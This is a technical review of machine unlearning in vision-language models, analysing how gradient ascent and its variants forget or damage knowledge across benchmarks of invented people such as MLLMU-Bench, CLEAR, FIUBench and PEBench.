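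Chew and colleagues concede that A3 is a strong assumption and present the bound as conditional. A3 requires every possible change to the weights to harm held-out knowledge. A network with billions of weights probably has many directions in which held-out answers hardly change, and a method that moved along one of them could escape the bound. Because A3 is meant to express the entanglement of pretrained knowledge, the proposition derives the harm that entanglement would cause but is not evidence that entanglement exists. If the same three assumptions held around the fine-tuned weights, and harm were measured from there, the same proof would also give a positive minimum harm for unlearning fine-tuned facts. The contrast between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge therefore depends on the choice of baseline as well as on how deeply the model has embedded each fact.

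### Where images enter

An image affects these results only by changing the gradients and therefore the inner products. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same three-factor formula to vision-language models trained on preferred and rejected answers. It attributes the squeezing effect to oversized gradients from rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. Such gradients also cause the effect in text-only models.

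If the image encoder and projector are fixed, an image question and a text question about Lena Forsberg both produce gradients over the same language-model weights. Unlearning with her photo will also suppress the model's answers to text questions about her if the inner product of these gradients is large and positive, but the text knowledge will survive if it is close to zero. The inner product of the image question's gradient with the gradients of text questions about other people determines how much unlearning harms the model's knowledge of them. Theory does not predict whether these inner products are larger within a modality than across modalities.

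If the projector is also trained, its updates can directly affect only the answers to questions that come with a picture. A text-only question never passes through the projector, so its loss has zero gradient there. Changes confined to the projector therefore cannot harm text-only answers, but they can leave the fact targeted for forgetting intact in text, and they may disturb the answer to any question with a picture.

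## Measurements inside the answer: which words gradient ascent suppresses

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the answer it trains on, including words that reveal nothing private. In *Forget the Token and Pixel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a multimodal model unlearn Donald Trump using the answer "The main person depicted in this picture is President Donald Trump." Over 16 passes, they recorded the log-probability of each word in that answer, given the picture and the correct earlier words. The name became less likely, as intended, but so did "The" and "main". When asked who was in the picture, the unlearned model wrote "The" over and over.

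The measured fall in the probability of "The" applies only to the first word of the answer, so "The" could still take over the rest of the output. At every later position, "The" is one of the alternatives to the correct word, and the squeezing effect shifts probability towards the most likely alternative. This would explain the repetition but not the first "The", whose probability ascent lowered directly. Presumably "The" was still the most likely first word, or changes to the shared weights restored its probability.

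The repeated word differs from run to run. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that LLaVA-7B produced whitespace or repeated tokens after unlearning Trump, and "image image image" after unlearning 20 concepts at once. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, the word was "often". Repetition is a sign of collapse, but the particular word probably reveals little about what the model has lost.

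### Conceptual and natural knowledge

Li, Zhang and colleagues divide what the model knows into two parts. Conceptual knowledge is information about the target, here the name. Natural knowledge is the ability to produce coherent sentences. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th word and $C$ is the set of positions that hold the name, they measure the two as

$$K_C=\sum_{i\in C}\frac{-1}{\log p_i},\qquad K_N=\sum_{i\notin C}\frac{-1}{\log p_i}.$$

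Both scores grow as the words become more likely, but very unevenly. A word with a probability of 0.99 contributes about 100, one at 0.5 contributes 1.4, and one at 0.01 contributes 0.2. A few words of which the model is nearly certain can therefore outweigh all the rest. (The natural-knowledge axis in their plot for LLaVA has labels only up to 6, which a single word at 0.85 would exceed, so they probably rescaled the values.)

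In their plot, plain gradient ascent sharply reduces both kinds of knowledge. They conclude that it causes collapse by removing natural knowledge along with the concept. This explanation is close to circular, because ascent minimises the sum of $\log p_i$ over the whole sentence and $K_N$ is a function of the same probabilities, so a successful run has to lower it. It is harder to explain why making "The" less likely in answers about one man should ruin the model's answers about other pictures. That depends on how strongly the answers share weights, which neither formula measures. The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge is still useful because it suggests testing whether the damage disappears when the ordinary words are spared.

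### Restricting ascent to the name

They ran that experiment on four models, using one training picture and ten training steps per concept. Ascent applied only to the name, while the other words of the same sentence received ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i\in C}\log p_i \;-\; \sum_{i\notin C}\log p_i.$$

This requires no retain set. They evaluated the models on MMUBench, a collection of pictures of well-known people, characters and styles, with three scores. Forgetting is the share of questions about new pictures of the target that the model no longer answers correctly. Specificity is its result on MM-Vet, a general benchmark. Diversity measures how many different words its answers contain. Higher is better for all three. The results for Donald Trump were:

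| Model | Method | Forgetting | Specificity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | plain ascent | 36.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| | ascent on the name only | 95.3 | 27.4 | 97.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | plain ascent | 24.7 | 29.5 | 74.5 |
| | ascent on the name only | 87.4 | 29.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen-VL | plain ascent | 12.0 | 17.6 | 95.9 |
| | ascent on the name only | 94.0 | 27.4 | 97.4 |
| Phi3 | plain ascent | 82.0 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
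| | ascent on the name only | 96.0 | 28.7 | 97.8 |

Under plain ascent, LLaVA-7B and Phi3 collapsed. Qwen-VL kept a varied vocabulary but lost about a third of its general ability compared with the restricted version. LLaVA-13B lost almost none, although its answers became more repetitive. It had also forgotten little, so it may have been at an earlier stage of the same decline. Li, Wei and colleagues observed that the 13-billion-parameter model changed more slowly than the smaller one, and that gradient ascent did more damage with more steps. A comparison after equal numbers of steps is therefore weak evidence of which model is more robust.

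The restricted version did well on all four models and on the comparison's two other concepts, Elon Musk and Hello Kitty. Its forgetting scores ranged from 81 to 96 and its specificity from 27 to 29. Gradient ascent on a name can therefore leave fluency and general ability intact, at least over ten steps.

However, the experiment both stops lowering the probability of the ordinary words and trains the model to produce them. That training could repair damage from ascent on the name. Separating the two effects would require a run with ascent on the name and no training on the other words, which Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report for language models. Their result shows that the combination works, but not that ascent on ordinary words was the sole cause of the collapse.

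The specificity score also doesn't test whether the model still recognises the people it is most likely to forget unintentionally. The score comes from MM-Vet, which tests general visual skills, so a model could keep its score and still lose the ability to recognise other politicians.

### Why a collapsed model can score low on forgetting

A model that writes only "The" has not named Donald Trump, so its forgetting score should be close to 100, but LLaVA-7B scored 36.3. Li, Wei and colleagues had already published the same score in 2024, with the same standard deviation and diversity score, so the two papers appear to report a single measurement rather than a replication.

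In a second assessment, also from the earlier paper, GPT-4 rated that model's answers from 1 (unrelated to the question) to 5 (a detailed and correct identification). The average was 1.8, so by that measure the model had mostly stopped recognising Trump.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the keyword scoring. Many of the test questions ask whether Trump is in the picture, with "yes" as the expected keyword. The collapsed LLaVA-7B scored below 5 on seven of eight general benchmarks but 67.1 on POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about objects. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 66.7. So either the model still wrote "yes" regardless of the picture, or the scoring program counted unreadable answers as "yes". Either way, the keyword test would record recognition where none existed.

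For Hello Kitty, plain ascent on LLaVA-7B has a forgetting score of 100.0 in the 2024 paper and 61.0 in the 2025 paper, although the diversity score is 13.8 in both. Forgetting scores for collapsed models are therefore hard to interpret, whether they are high or low. Part of the restricted method's advantage on LLaVA-7B may come from answering "No" in a form the scorer can read. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also gained 82 points on Qwen-VL, whose output had not become repetitive.

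### How to find the words that matter

The name in the Trump sentence is easy to mark by hand, but private facts are often harder to isolate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of text-only unlearning, gives the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Gradient ascent on "The author of" or "was born in" does needless harm, but a program has to identify those words.

Researchers working on text-only models have proposed several ways to choose which words to unlearn. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares two assistant models, one trained on all the data and one on the retain set alone, and selects the words on which they disagree. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) selects the words whose predictions depend most on the knowledge to be removed, and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the selection from the forget and retain losses. Another option is to limit how far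 each word's probability can fall. UNDIAL, one of the methods in *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), subtracts a fixed amount from a word's original logit and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. It can do this for the whole answer or only for selected words such as names.

In a multimodal model, a simpler test is to change the picture. ViKeR, the method of Cai and colleagues, gives the original model the same question and partial answer with photos of five unrelated celebrities, then averages its predictions to get a reference probability $R_i(v)$ for every candidate word $v$ at position $i$. A word that stays almost certain whoever is in the photo is a normal token. Key tokens are those at positions where the reference probabilities are spread over many candidates, and so have high entropy. In an answer ending in "Copenhagen", which the model writes as "C", "open" and "hagen",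 the first two pieces are key tokens, while "hagen" is a normal token because it follows almost automatically from them.

Cai and colleagues examined this answer after plain gradient ascent and found that the ordinary words had changed so much that the model predicted "This am", while "C" and "open" tended to survive. This is worse than in the Trump experiment, where the name was suppressed along with the other words. The forget sets may explain the difference. Every training sentence about Trump contains his name, whereas a forget set with dozens of people repeats phrases such as "The person in the image" far more often than any one city. Ascent therefore suppresses the common phrases many times, but each private fact only a few times.

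Some of the sample answers fit this account. After plain gradient ascent on 10% of the people in MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered a question about someone's city with a Korean fragment that roughly means "living in New York City and carrying out engineering projects". The correct city was San Francisco. The model also answered in broken Korean when asked about the hobby of a person it was supposed to remember. Switching languages is one way to shift probability away from common English words while the answer still makes some sense.

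### What the key-token penalty changes

ViKeR adds a penalty to plain ascent, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from the reference probabilities. At each position, the gradient of the combined loss is

$$\sum_v \big(\mathbb{1}[v=y_i]-\lambda R_i(v)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v\mid I,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct word and $\mathbb{1}[v=y_i]$ equals 1 for that word and 0 for all others. Training moves against this gradient, so a positive coefficient pushes a word down and a negative one pushes it up.

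Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$. A normal token with a reference probability of 1 has a coefficient of 0.5, so ascent suppresses it at half strength. A key token with a reference probability of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.95, which is nearly full strength. A rival word with a reference probability of 0.2 has a coefficient of −0.1 and becomes more likely. The method therefore suppresses ordinary words less and shifts the lost probability toward plausible alternatives.

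Cai and colleagues tested it with image questions from MLLMU-Bench. "Clean text" in the table is the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that an answer to a forget question is not gibberish. The last two columns give ROUGE-L for people the model should remember.

| People forgotten | Method | Accuracy on forget questions | Clean text | Retain set | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
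| 10% | plain ascent | 25.3 | 83.7 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| | NPO | 30.8 | 89.9 | 29.7 | 23.2 |
| | ViKeR | 30.4 | 95.4 | 32.4 | 24.6 |
| 15% | plain ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | NPO | 7.1 | 50.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| | ViKeR | 32.0 | 93.2 | 52.7 | 33.2 |

Before unlearning, the model scored about 50 on the retain set and 22.6 on celebrities. Its baseline on the forget questions, measured before it saw the profiles, was 25.2% in the 10% task and 28.0% in the 15% task.

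Plain ascent looks almost perfect on forgetting in the 10% task, but the retain score fell by more than half. Increasing the forget set to 15% destroyed the model. ViKeR's advantage over NPO is small in the 10% task and very large in the 15% task. However, its scores in the 15% task are suspicious because they are higher than the original model's, by more than ten points for celebrities. Unlearning cannot have taught the model new facts about celebrities, so ROUGE-L must partly reflect changes in phrasing or length.

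The gradient formula explains less of this than it seems to. In the 10% task, Cai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05, which reduces the pressure on ordinary words by only 5%. Such a small reduction would hardly matter unless the run was already close to collapse.

One control experiment took the reference probabilities from the person's own photo instead of the celebrities' photos. This hardly changes the treatment of ordinary words, since by definition their probabilities barely depend on who is in the picture. Only the key tokens are treated differently, because the reference now contains the private answer. In the 15% task, this version scored zero on everything, just like plain ascent. If it used the same $\lambda$ as the full method, then reducing the suppression of ordinary words was not enough to prevent collapse, and the model also needed plausible alternatives at the positions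 of the private facts. This complicates the account in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, which attributes the collapse to ascent on the ordinary words.

Fluent output doesn't guarantee that neighbouring facts survive, either. On *CLEAR*, Cai and colleagues asked the unlearned models to name the people in photos. They set $\lambda$ to 10, which turns gradient ascent on common words into gradient descent at nine times the strength. ViKeR's answers were 93% clean, but it named only 4.2% of the people in the retain set, against 0.8% for NPO and none for plain ascent. Cai and colleagues don't report the original model's recognition rate, so the exact loss is unknown, but the result suggests that protecting common words preserves fluency much better than knowledge of other people's names.

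### Ascent on hallucinated objects

Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EFUF*, used restricted ascent to try to stop models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture, such as the landing gear of an aeroplane whose wheels are out of sight.

Their method has the model describe a set of pictures, then uses CLIP to score how well each object in the descriptions matches some part of the image. Objects scoring below 23 count as hallucinated and those above 32 as real. In 200 descriptions that the researchers labelled by hand, about 2% of the objects in each group were misclassified. The method applies gradient ascent to the clause containing a hallucinated object, up to the next punctuation mark, so ascent also affects some ordinary words. It trains the model normally on clauses with real objects and on whole descriptions with a high average score. Training changes only the layers that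 map image features to the language model's input.

On LLaVA, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 41.9%, and results on general benchmarks hardly moved. The more informative results for the question of ordinary words come from variants of the method on MiniGPT4, another early multimodal model:

| Variant | Descriptions with hallucinated objects | Perplexity score (lower is more fluent) |
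|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 0.134 |
| Ascent and training on whole descriptions | 42.4% | 0.120 |
| Ascent and training on clauses only | 36.1% | 0.170 |
| Clauses, plus training on whole descriptions | 38.9% | 0.121 |

The second row, where ascent covers the most ordinary words, has the most fluent output, which suggests that ascent on ordinary words is not what ruins fluency. The third row restricts ascent to a clause and has the least fluent output, which Xing and colleagues describe as often fragmented and incoherent. Ordinary training on complete descriptions restores fluency. In this setting, fluency depended more on what else the model trained on than on how narrowly ascent was targeted. The clause-only variant's training examples also all stop mid-description, which may teach the model to write fragments.

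Restricted ascent still has no natural stopping point, so its strength also matters. With a different model, ShareGPT4V, raising the weight on ascent from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects from 36.9% to 21.0% but worsened the perplexity score from 0.154 to 0.243.

A typical privacy request differs from both this experiment and the Trump experiment. A hallucinated object is a mistake that can be checked against the picture, and a celebrity's name is a short string that stays the same in every answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested eight concepts with names of one to five tokens and found that longer names generally needed more training steps. A medical history or a home address can be worded in many ways, and a list of words to suppress may miss most of them.

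### What replaces the name

After restricted ascent, the model identified Donald Trump as "President Obama". It still produced the sentence around the name, including the word "President", so another president's name was a natural completion. Li, Zhang and colleagues present such fabrication as an advantage, because the answers remain fluent and varied without extra training data. By contrast, *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts hallucinated and misleading answers among the undesirable side effects of unlearning.

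Accepting a wrong name has some justification. Li, Wei and colleagues showed LLaVA photos of 190 private people it could not have seen in training. It usually gave a vague answer such as "a man" or a common name such as "John", rather than saying it didn't know them. A wrong guess is therefore close to what a retrained model would produce. But it is also a new false statement about the person whose name the model guesses, and a forgetting score based on the original name counts it as a success.

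Other answers are unlike what a retrained model would probably write. After unlearning Joe Biden, the model described a picture of him as a man in a suit "who is not the actual former U.S. President". Asked who pioneered reusable rockets, a model that had unlearned Elon Musk credited SpaceX and added that its founder was not the man in the image. The name no longer appears in these answers, but the denials still indicate who is pictured. Someone who had never seen either face would have no reason to rule out those particular identities.

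## Benchmarks with invented people: forgetting and retention after gradient ascent

Most measurements of what gradient ascent removes and damages come from experiments in which a model first learns about invented people and then unlearns some of them. Four benchmarks for multimodal models use this design, and plain gradient ascent harmed retained knowledge on all four. The harm ranged from losing about a third of the fill-in-the-blank answers to complete collapse.

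### What the two-stage design can settle

Two of the benchmarks, MLLMU-Bench and *CLEAR*, cover the biographies of invented people. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third, FIUBench, which pairs computer-generated faces with names, addresses, health records and criminal histories. The fourth, *PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), places each invented person in the same 40 scenes, so researchers can make a model unlearn either a person or a kind of event.

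| | MLLMU-Bench | CLEAR | FIUBench | PEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 500 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Material per person | 14 questions, half with a picture | 20 text questions, about 19 captioned pictures | 20 questions about a picture | 40 pictures, one per scene |
| Forgotten in the main runs | 25, 50 or 75 people | 20 people | 20 people | 20 people or 5 scenes |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Idefics2-8B | LLaVA with Llama 2 7B, Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-Phi 3B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | LLaVA 7B |

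Because the invented facts come only from fine-tuning, researchers can train a second copy of the original model on the retain set alone for comparison. This retain-only model usually scores above zero on the forget set because it can guess some answers. In FIUBench, for example, the smaller retain-only model still produces 13.3% of the keywords in the answers about people it has never seen. A method that scores far below that has done more than remove the invented facts.

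Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this design does not cover information a model acquired in pretraining. The retained people also resemble the forgotten ones far more than two random facts on the web resemble each other, because the same generator wrote their profiles and the questions follow the same patterns. By the gradient argument, this similarity should increase interference, so the retain scores may overstate the harm a real deletion request would do to unrelated facts. A low score after unlearning is also weak evidence of forgetting if the model never learned the fact properly.

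### MLLMU-Bench: similar losses for targeted and untargeted people

Liu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B unlearn 25 of the 500 invented people. The table gives the model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions, as a percentage, and its factuality score, from 1 to 10.

| Method | Blanks: forget set | Blanks: retain set | Blanks: celebrities | Factuality: forget set | Factuality: retain set | Factuality: celebrities |
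|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25.81 | 27.83 | 17.35 | 6.78 | 6.41 | 5.47 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.19 | 18.96 | 8.66 | 3.38 | 2.97 | 3.42 |
| Gradient difference | 16.00 | 16.90 | 9.31 | 3.05 | 4.14 | 3.26 |
| KL minimisation | 20.46 | 21.03 | 14.53 | 5.04 | 4.20 | 3.49 |
| NPO | 22.76 | 21.37 | 15.16 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 4.63 |

Gradient ascent lowered fill-in-the-blank accuracy by 8.6 points on the forget set, 8.9 on the retain set and 8.7 on the celebrity set. The model lost about a third of its correct answers on the first two sets and half of those about celebrities. The celebrities appeared in neither the fine-tuning nor the unlearning data, so unlearning had also damaged pretrained knowledge.

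Some of this loss may reflect trouble with the fill-in-the-blank format rather than forgetting. But the factuality score, which does not depend on that format, also fell, by 3.4 points on both the forget set and the retain set and by about 2 points on celebrities.

But a model can score low on factuality without having lost the fact. Liu and colleagues also tested a system prompt that told the model to give no personal information. The prompt lowered factuality on the forget set from 6.78 to 4.51 without changing any weights. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell only to 23.81%, so it is the better indicator of lost knowledge here, despite its format problem.

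The multiple-choice results need more caution because the published table for 5% forgetting gives identical accuracies for LLaVA and Idefics2 in several places. Before unlearning, both models score 47.86% on the test set of new poses and reworded questions, and 46.11% on the retain set. After gradient ascent, both score 38.40% on the test set and 39.09% on the retain set. After KL minimisation, both score 45.20% and 38.83%, respectively. Two models of different design are unlikely to match to the hundredth of a point six times, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

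LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set, which has no such duplicate, fell from 51.70% to 44.40%. Cai and colleagues measured roughly 25% for LLaVA before it was trained on the profiles. Measured against that baseline, gradient ascent left most of the targeted knowledge in place while damaging knowledge that should have been retained.

The runs with more people to forget look much the same:

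| People forgotten | Blanks: forget set | Blanks: retain set | Blanks: celebrities | Factuality: forget set | Factuality: retain set | Factuality: celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.97 → 20.91 | 28.49 → 19.52 | 17.35 → 10.53 | 6.40 → 3.51 | 5.44 → 3.36 | 5.47 → 3.43 |
| 75 | 26.62 → 17.33 | 28.51 → 19.14 | 17.35 → 10.13 | 6.34 → 3.51 | 5.46 → 3.66 | 5.47 → 3.54 |

The similar results are surprising because, with a fixed number of passes, 75 people require three times as many updates as 25, and in theory more updates should cause more damage. Liu and colleagues mention carefully tuning the settings in one comparison, so they may have chosen settings for each run that kept the model from collapsing. If so, the results reflect those choices as much as the method.

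The other three methods were not clearly more selective. Gradient difference also trains on retained examples, yet the model filled in fewer blanks correctly on the retain set than after plain ascent, though its factuality was better. KL minimisation and NPO did less damage but also removed less. After NPO, the model filled in 12% fewer blanks correctly on the forget set and 23% fewer on the retain set. Its factuality score, however, fell more on the forget set (by half) than on the retain set (by about a third).

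Idefics2-8B, a model from a different family, behaved similarly. After gradient ascent on 25 people, its fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell from 44.75% to 30.07% on the forget set, from 42.35% to 28.01% on the retain set and from 20.05% to 15.07% on celebrities. Liu and colleagues also compared unlearning methods and found that, for both models, stronger forgetting tended to come with lower scores on the two general benchmarks, MMMU and LLaVA-Bench.

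Wrong answers about retained people often came from elsewhere in their own profiles. One unlearned model answered "University of British Columbia" when asked where a retained person had studied, apparently because that person lived in Vancouver. Other errors look like common answers from the dataset. After gradient ascent, the model described a software engineer from the forget set as an environmental scientist. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *MMUNLEARNER* to test their own method, and their model placed a retained architect in environmental science after gradient ascent. Lena Forsberg is also an environmental scientist, so the occupation may be frequent among the profiles. The squeezing effect would predict that a model falls back on frequent answers.

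### PEBench: the model stops naming almost everyone it was taught

In PEBench, a model put through gradient ascent could name even fewer of the people it was meant to remember. Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA to name 200 invented people and describe the scenes around them, then had it unlearn the names of 20. The first column below covers the forgotten people, shown in pictures that were not in the unlearning data. The real people include famous singers and characters such as Harry Potter.

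| Method | Forgotten people not named (%) | Retained people named (%) | Real people named (%) | Scene description (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 0.98 |
| Retain-only model | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 3.9 | 71.6 | 0.91 |
| Gradient difference | 98.9 | 21.5 | 76.9 | 0.86 |
| KL minimisation | 99.7 | 5.0 | 73.9 | 0.81 |
| "I don't know" training | 100.0 | 4.1 | 86.6 | 0.89 |

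The perfect score in the first column means little, because after gradient ascent the model could name hardly any of the other 180 people either. It had lost one narrow skill, naming the faces it had learned in fine-tuning, but it still described the scenes well and named most of the real people. Its score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in pictures, fell only from 85.9 to 78.0.

The gradient argument explains this pattern fairly well. Every training example pairs a face with a name, so the updates for the 20 forgotten people should resemble those for the other 180. Scene descriptions use different words and probably depend on partly different weights. The real people fall in between because naming them is the same task, but the model learned their names in pretraining.

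Methods that don't use ascent can also cause this damage. The last row comes from ordinary training on answers such as "I do not know the answer", combined with training on the retain set. This method never raises the loss on anything, yet the model named only 4.1% of the retained people. Training a model to withhold 20 names may make it withhold names in general.

Events gave nearly the opposite result. Xu and colleagues had the model forget five scenes, and GPT-4 scored its descriptions on a scale where 0 matches the original description and 1 matches the retain-only model's. Gradient ascent scored 0.51, so the model forgot the scenes only partly. Its score on retained scenes fell from 0.99 to 0.62. Gradient difference kept that score at 0.88 and KL minimisation kept it at 0.84, both with slightly better forgetting than plain ascent. After gradient ascent, the model named 78.5% of the people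 in those pictures, down from 100%.

A scene is hard for a model to forget because most of it is visible in the picture. A model that had never seen the training description could still describe much of the picture, but it could not infer an invented name from a face. Ma and colleagues exclude visible attributes from their definition of unlearning, arguing that the user already has the picture and that suppressing what it shows would damage the model's vision.

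When both kinds of forgetting were required at once, the model forgot less and again lost less of what it was meant to retain. Gradient difference removed the names of the forgotten people in 55.0% of cases instead of 98.9%, and the model kept 39.7% of the retained names instead of 21.5%.

### FIUBench: similar forgetting scores, very different models

Ma and colleagues stopped their runs early, based on the training loss, to avoid destroying the models completely. The forget set covered 20 people, with 20 questions about each. "Graded answers" in the table is GPT-4o mini's score out of 100 for answers about retained people. "General benchmarks" combines two tests of visual ability and appears to be rescaled so that the retain-only model gets 100. "Keywords" is the share of private details about the forgotten people that the model still produced.

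| Model | Method | Retained people: ROUGE-L | Retained people: graded answers | General benchmarks | Forgotten people: keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi 3B | retain-only model | 93.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 13.3 |
| | gradient ascent | 50.6 | 10.0 | 60.8 | 14.0 |
| | gradient difference | 70.2 | 37.1 | 79.5 | 18.9 |
| | KL minimisation | 90.3 | 56.7 | 93.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | retain-only model | 88.8 | 80.2 | 100.0 | 14.8 |
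| | gradient ascent | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| | gradient difference | 64.2 | 23.7 | 52.1 | 21.9 |
| | KL minimisation | 55.6 | 27.9 | 60.5 | 4.5 |

On the smaller model, gradient ascent hit the forgetting target almost exactly, with the model giving 14.0% of the keywords, compared with 13.3% for the retain-only model. But it also removed nearly everything the model had learned about the other 380 people. The graded answers about them, at 10.0, are a better guide to what survived than their ROUGE-L score of 50.6, because LLaVA-Phi scored 53.6 on ROUGE-L for a sample of the questions before it had learned anything about these people, just by answering in the right style.

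The larger model collapsed despite early stopping. Its score on the general benchmarks fell to zero, and it produced only 1.6% of the keywords, far fewer than a model never trained on the forgotten people. Yet its combined forgetting score was 93.2, against 93.4 for the retain-only model. Half of that score comes from a statistical comparison with the retain-only model's truth ratios, and the rest rewards low values on three other tests. Neither part penalises a broken model, so the forgetting score should be read alongside the retention scores.

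For the smaller model, KL minimisation preserved the most knowledge of the three ascent-based methods, but 41.2% of the keywords remained. This puts it at an earlier point on the same trade-off between forgetting and retention, so the results do not establish that the KL penalty preserves more knowledge for the same amount of forgetting.

Ma and colleagues also varied the share of people to be forgotten. At 1%, every method struggled to forget. At 5%, gradient difference succeeded while keeping about 60% of the model's utility, a combined score for retained and general knowledge. At 10%, all the ascent-based methods forgot completely, but utility fell to around 20%. Ma and colleagues conclude that models struggle to forget very small amounts of knowledge. But if the other settings stayed the same, the 1% runs may just have been too short. The 80 questions about four people fit into a single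 batch of 128, so eight passes give only eight updates, compared with about 50 for forty people.

Another of their experiments tested which weights need to change. With gradient difference on the smaller model, training only the projector lowered a score for remaining traces of private facts to 12.6, close to the 13.0 reached by training the projector and language model together. Training only the language model left it at 18.8. Utility was similar in all three cases, between 61 and 65. However, FIUBench always shows the face, and text-only questions bypass the projector, so after projector-only training the private facts may have remained available to anyone who typed the name.

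Forgetting also depended on the form of the training examples. In one variant, gradient difference used written descriptions of each person instead of the original questions and answers. Utility rose to 73.5, but the trace score was 50.1. A company that has kept someone's personal data but not the exact training examples might therefore get much weaker forgetting.

### CLEAR: zero on both sides

The main results for *CLEAR* are the worst among the four benchmarks. Dontsov and colleagues unlearned 20 of the 200 invented authors, using both the text questions and the captioned pictures about them.

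| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Real faces and everyday questions | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Retain-only model | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

A forget score of 0.00 is too low, since the retain-only model gets 0.19. Forget quality, which measures resemblance to a retrained model, confirms this. It was 0.85 before unlearning and all four methods lowered it, so by this measure the model was better before any attempt to remove the invented authors.

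A single failed component brings these combined scores to zero, so the zeros don't mean that the model lost every ability, and the table does not show which component failed. The model kept about half of its score on real faces and everyday visual questions. Still, losing even one component completely on the 180 retained authors is a severe failure.

Plain ascent has a retain score of 0.00 in both tables, but the zeros for gradient difference and KL minimisation are less certain. The second table, on unlearning with different kinds of data, gives gradient difference a retain score of 0.51 and KL minimisation 0.35 when text and pictures are used together. The surrounding discussion is consistent with the zeros, however, and the gradient-difference row may be a copying error because it is identical to the row below it, which is for another method.

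Dontsov and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2-VL-2B, a newer and smaller model, instead of using LoRA. Gradient ascent lowered the forget score from 0.40 to 0.05, the same as the retain-only model's, but it also lowered the retain score from 0.65 to 0.10. The retain score was 0.15 after gradient difference, 0.04 after KL minimisation and 0.20 after NPO. The loss of retained knowledge is therefore not specific to LLaVA or to LoRA.

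### Why the damage ranges from partial to total

The damage from plain ascent depends heavily on how long it runs. These experiments used similar learning rates but very different numbers of updates. The last two columns below are estimates from the published settings. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each trainable weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how much any weight can change.

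| Experiment with gradient ascent | Passes | Examples per update | Learning rate | Updates | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, original run on LLaVA | 5 | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1,900 | 0.019 |
| CLEAR, Huo and colleagues' run on LLaVA | 2 | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 190 | 0.004 |
| FIUBench | up to 8 | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 30 | 0.0006 |
| PEBench, people | 1 | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | at most 50 | 0.0005 |

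The original *CLEAR* run allowed the weights to move about five times as far as in Huo and colleagues' run and about 30 times as far as in FIUBench or PEBench, which could easily explain its scores of zero. But training length is not the whole explanation, because the 11-billion-parameter model in FIUBench collapsed within about 30 updates. Ma and colleagues trained much larger LoRA matrices than Dontsov and colleagues (rank 128 against rank 8) and also trained the projector, so each update could change more of the model. In PEBench, training suppresses the same kind of answer in every example, which may be why 50 updates were enough to remove nearly every name.

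The effect of longer unlearning is clearer within a single experiment. Ma and colleagues found that with gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation, forgetting improved and utility declined as unlearning continued, at a different rate for each method. They advise stopping as soon as forgetting is acceptable.

Dontsov and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all 11 methods, which makes their comparison harder to interpret. A run long enough for "I don't know" training can be far too long for gradient ascent, which got its zeros under settings that nobody had chosen for it. A shorter run might have scored better, though the other benchmarks give little reason to expect selective forgetting.

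Huo and colleagues warn against relying on *CLEAR* and treat its results as useful references, not decisive evidence. In their experiments, even minor changes to the hyperparameters caused complete collapse, with 0% accuracy on both multiple-choice and written answers. They attribute this to the pictures, because the image generator did not always give the same invented author a consistent face, which could make the visual features unstable.

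Inconsistent faces can't be the main cause, though they may contribute. Dontsov and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on two text-only models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using the same invented authors without pictures. Both models scored 0.00 on the forget and retain sets. Those runs also lasted five passes, so excessive training is a more likely explanation.

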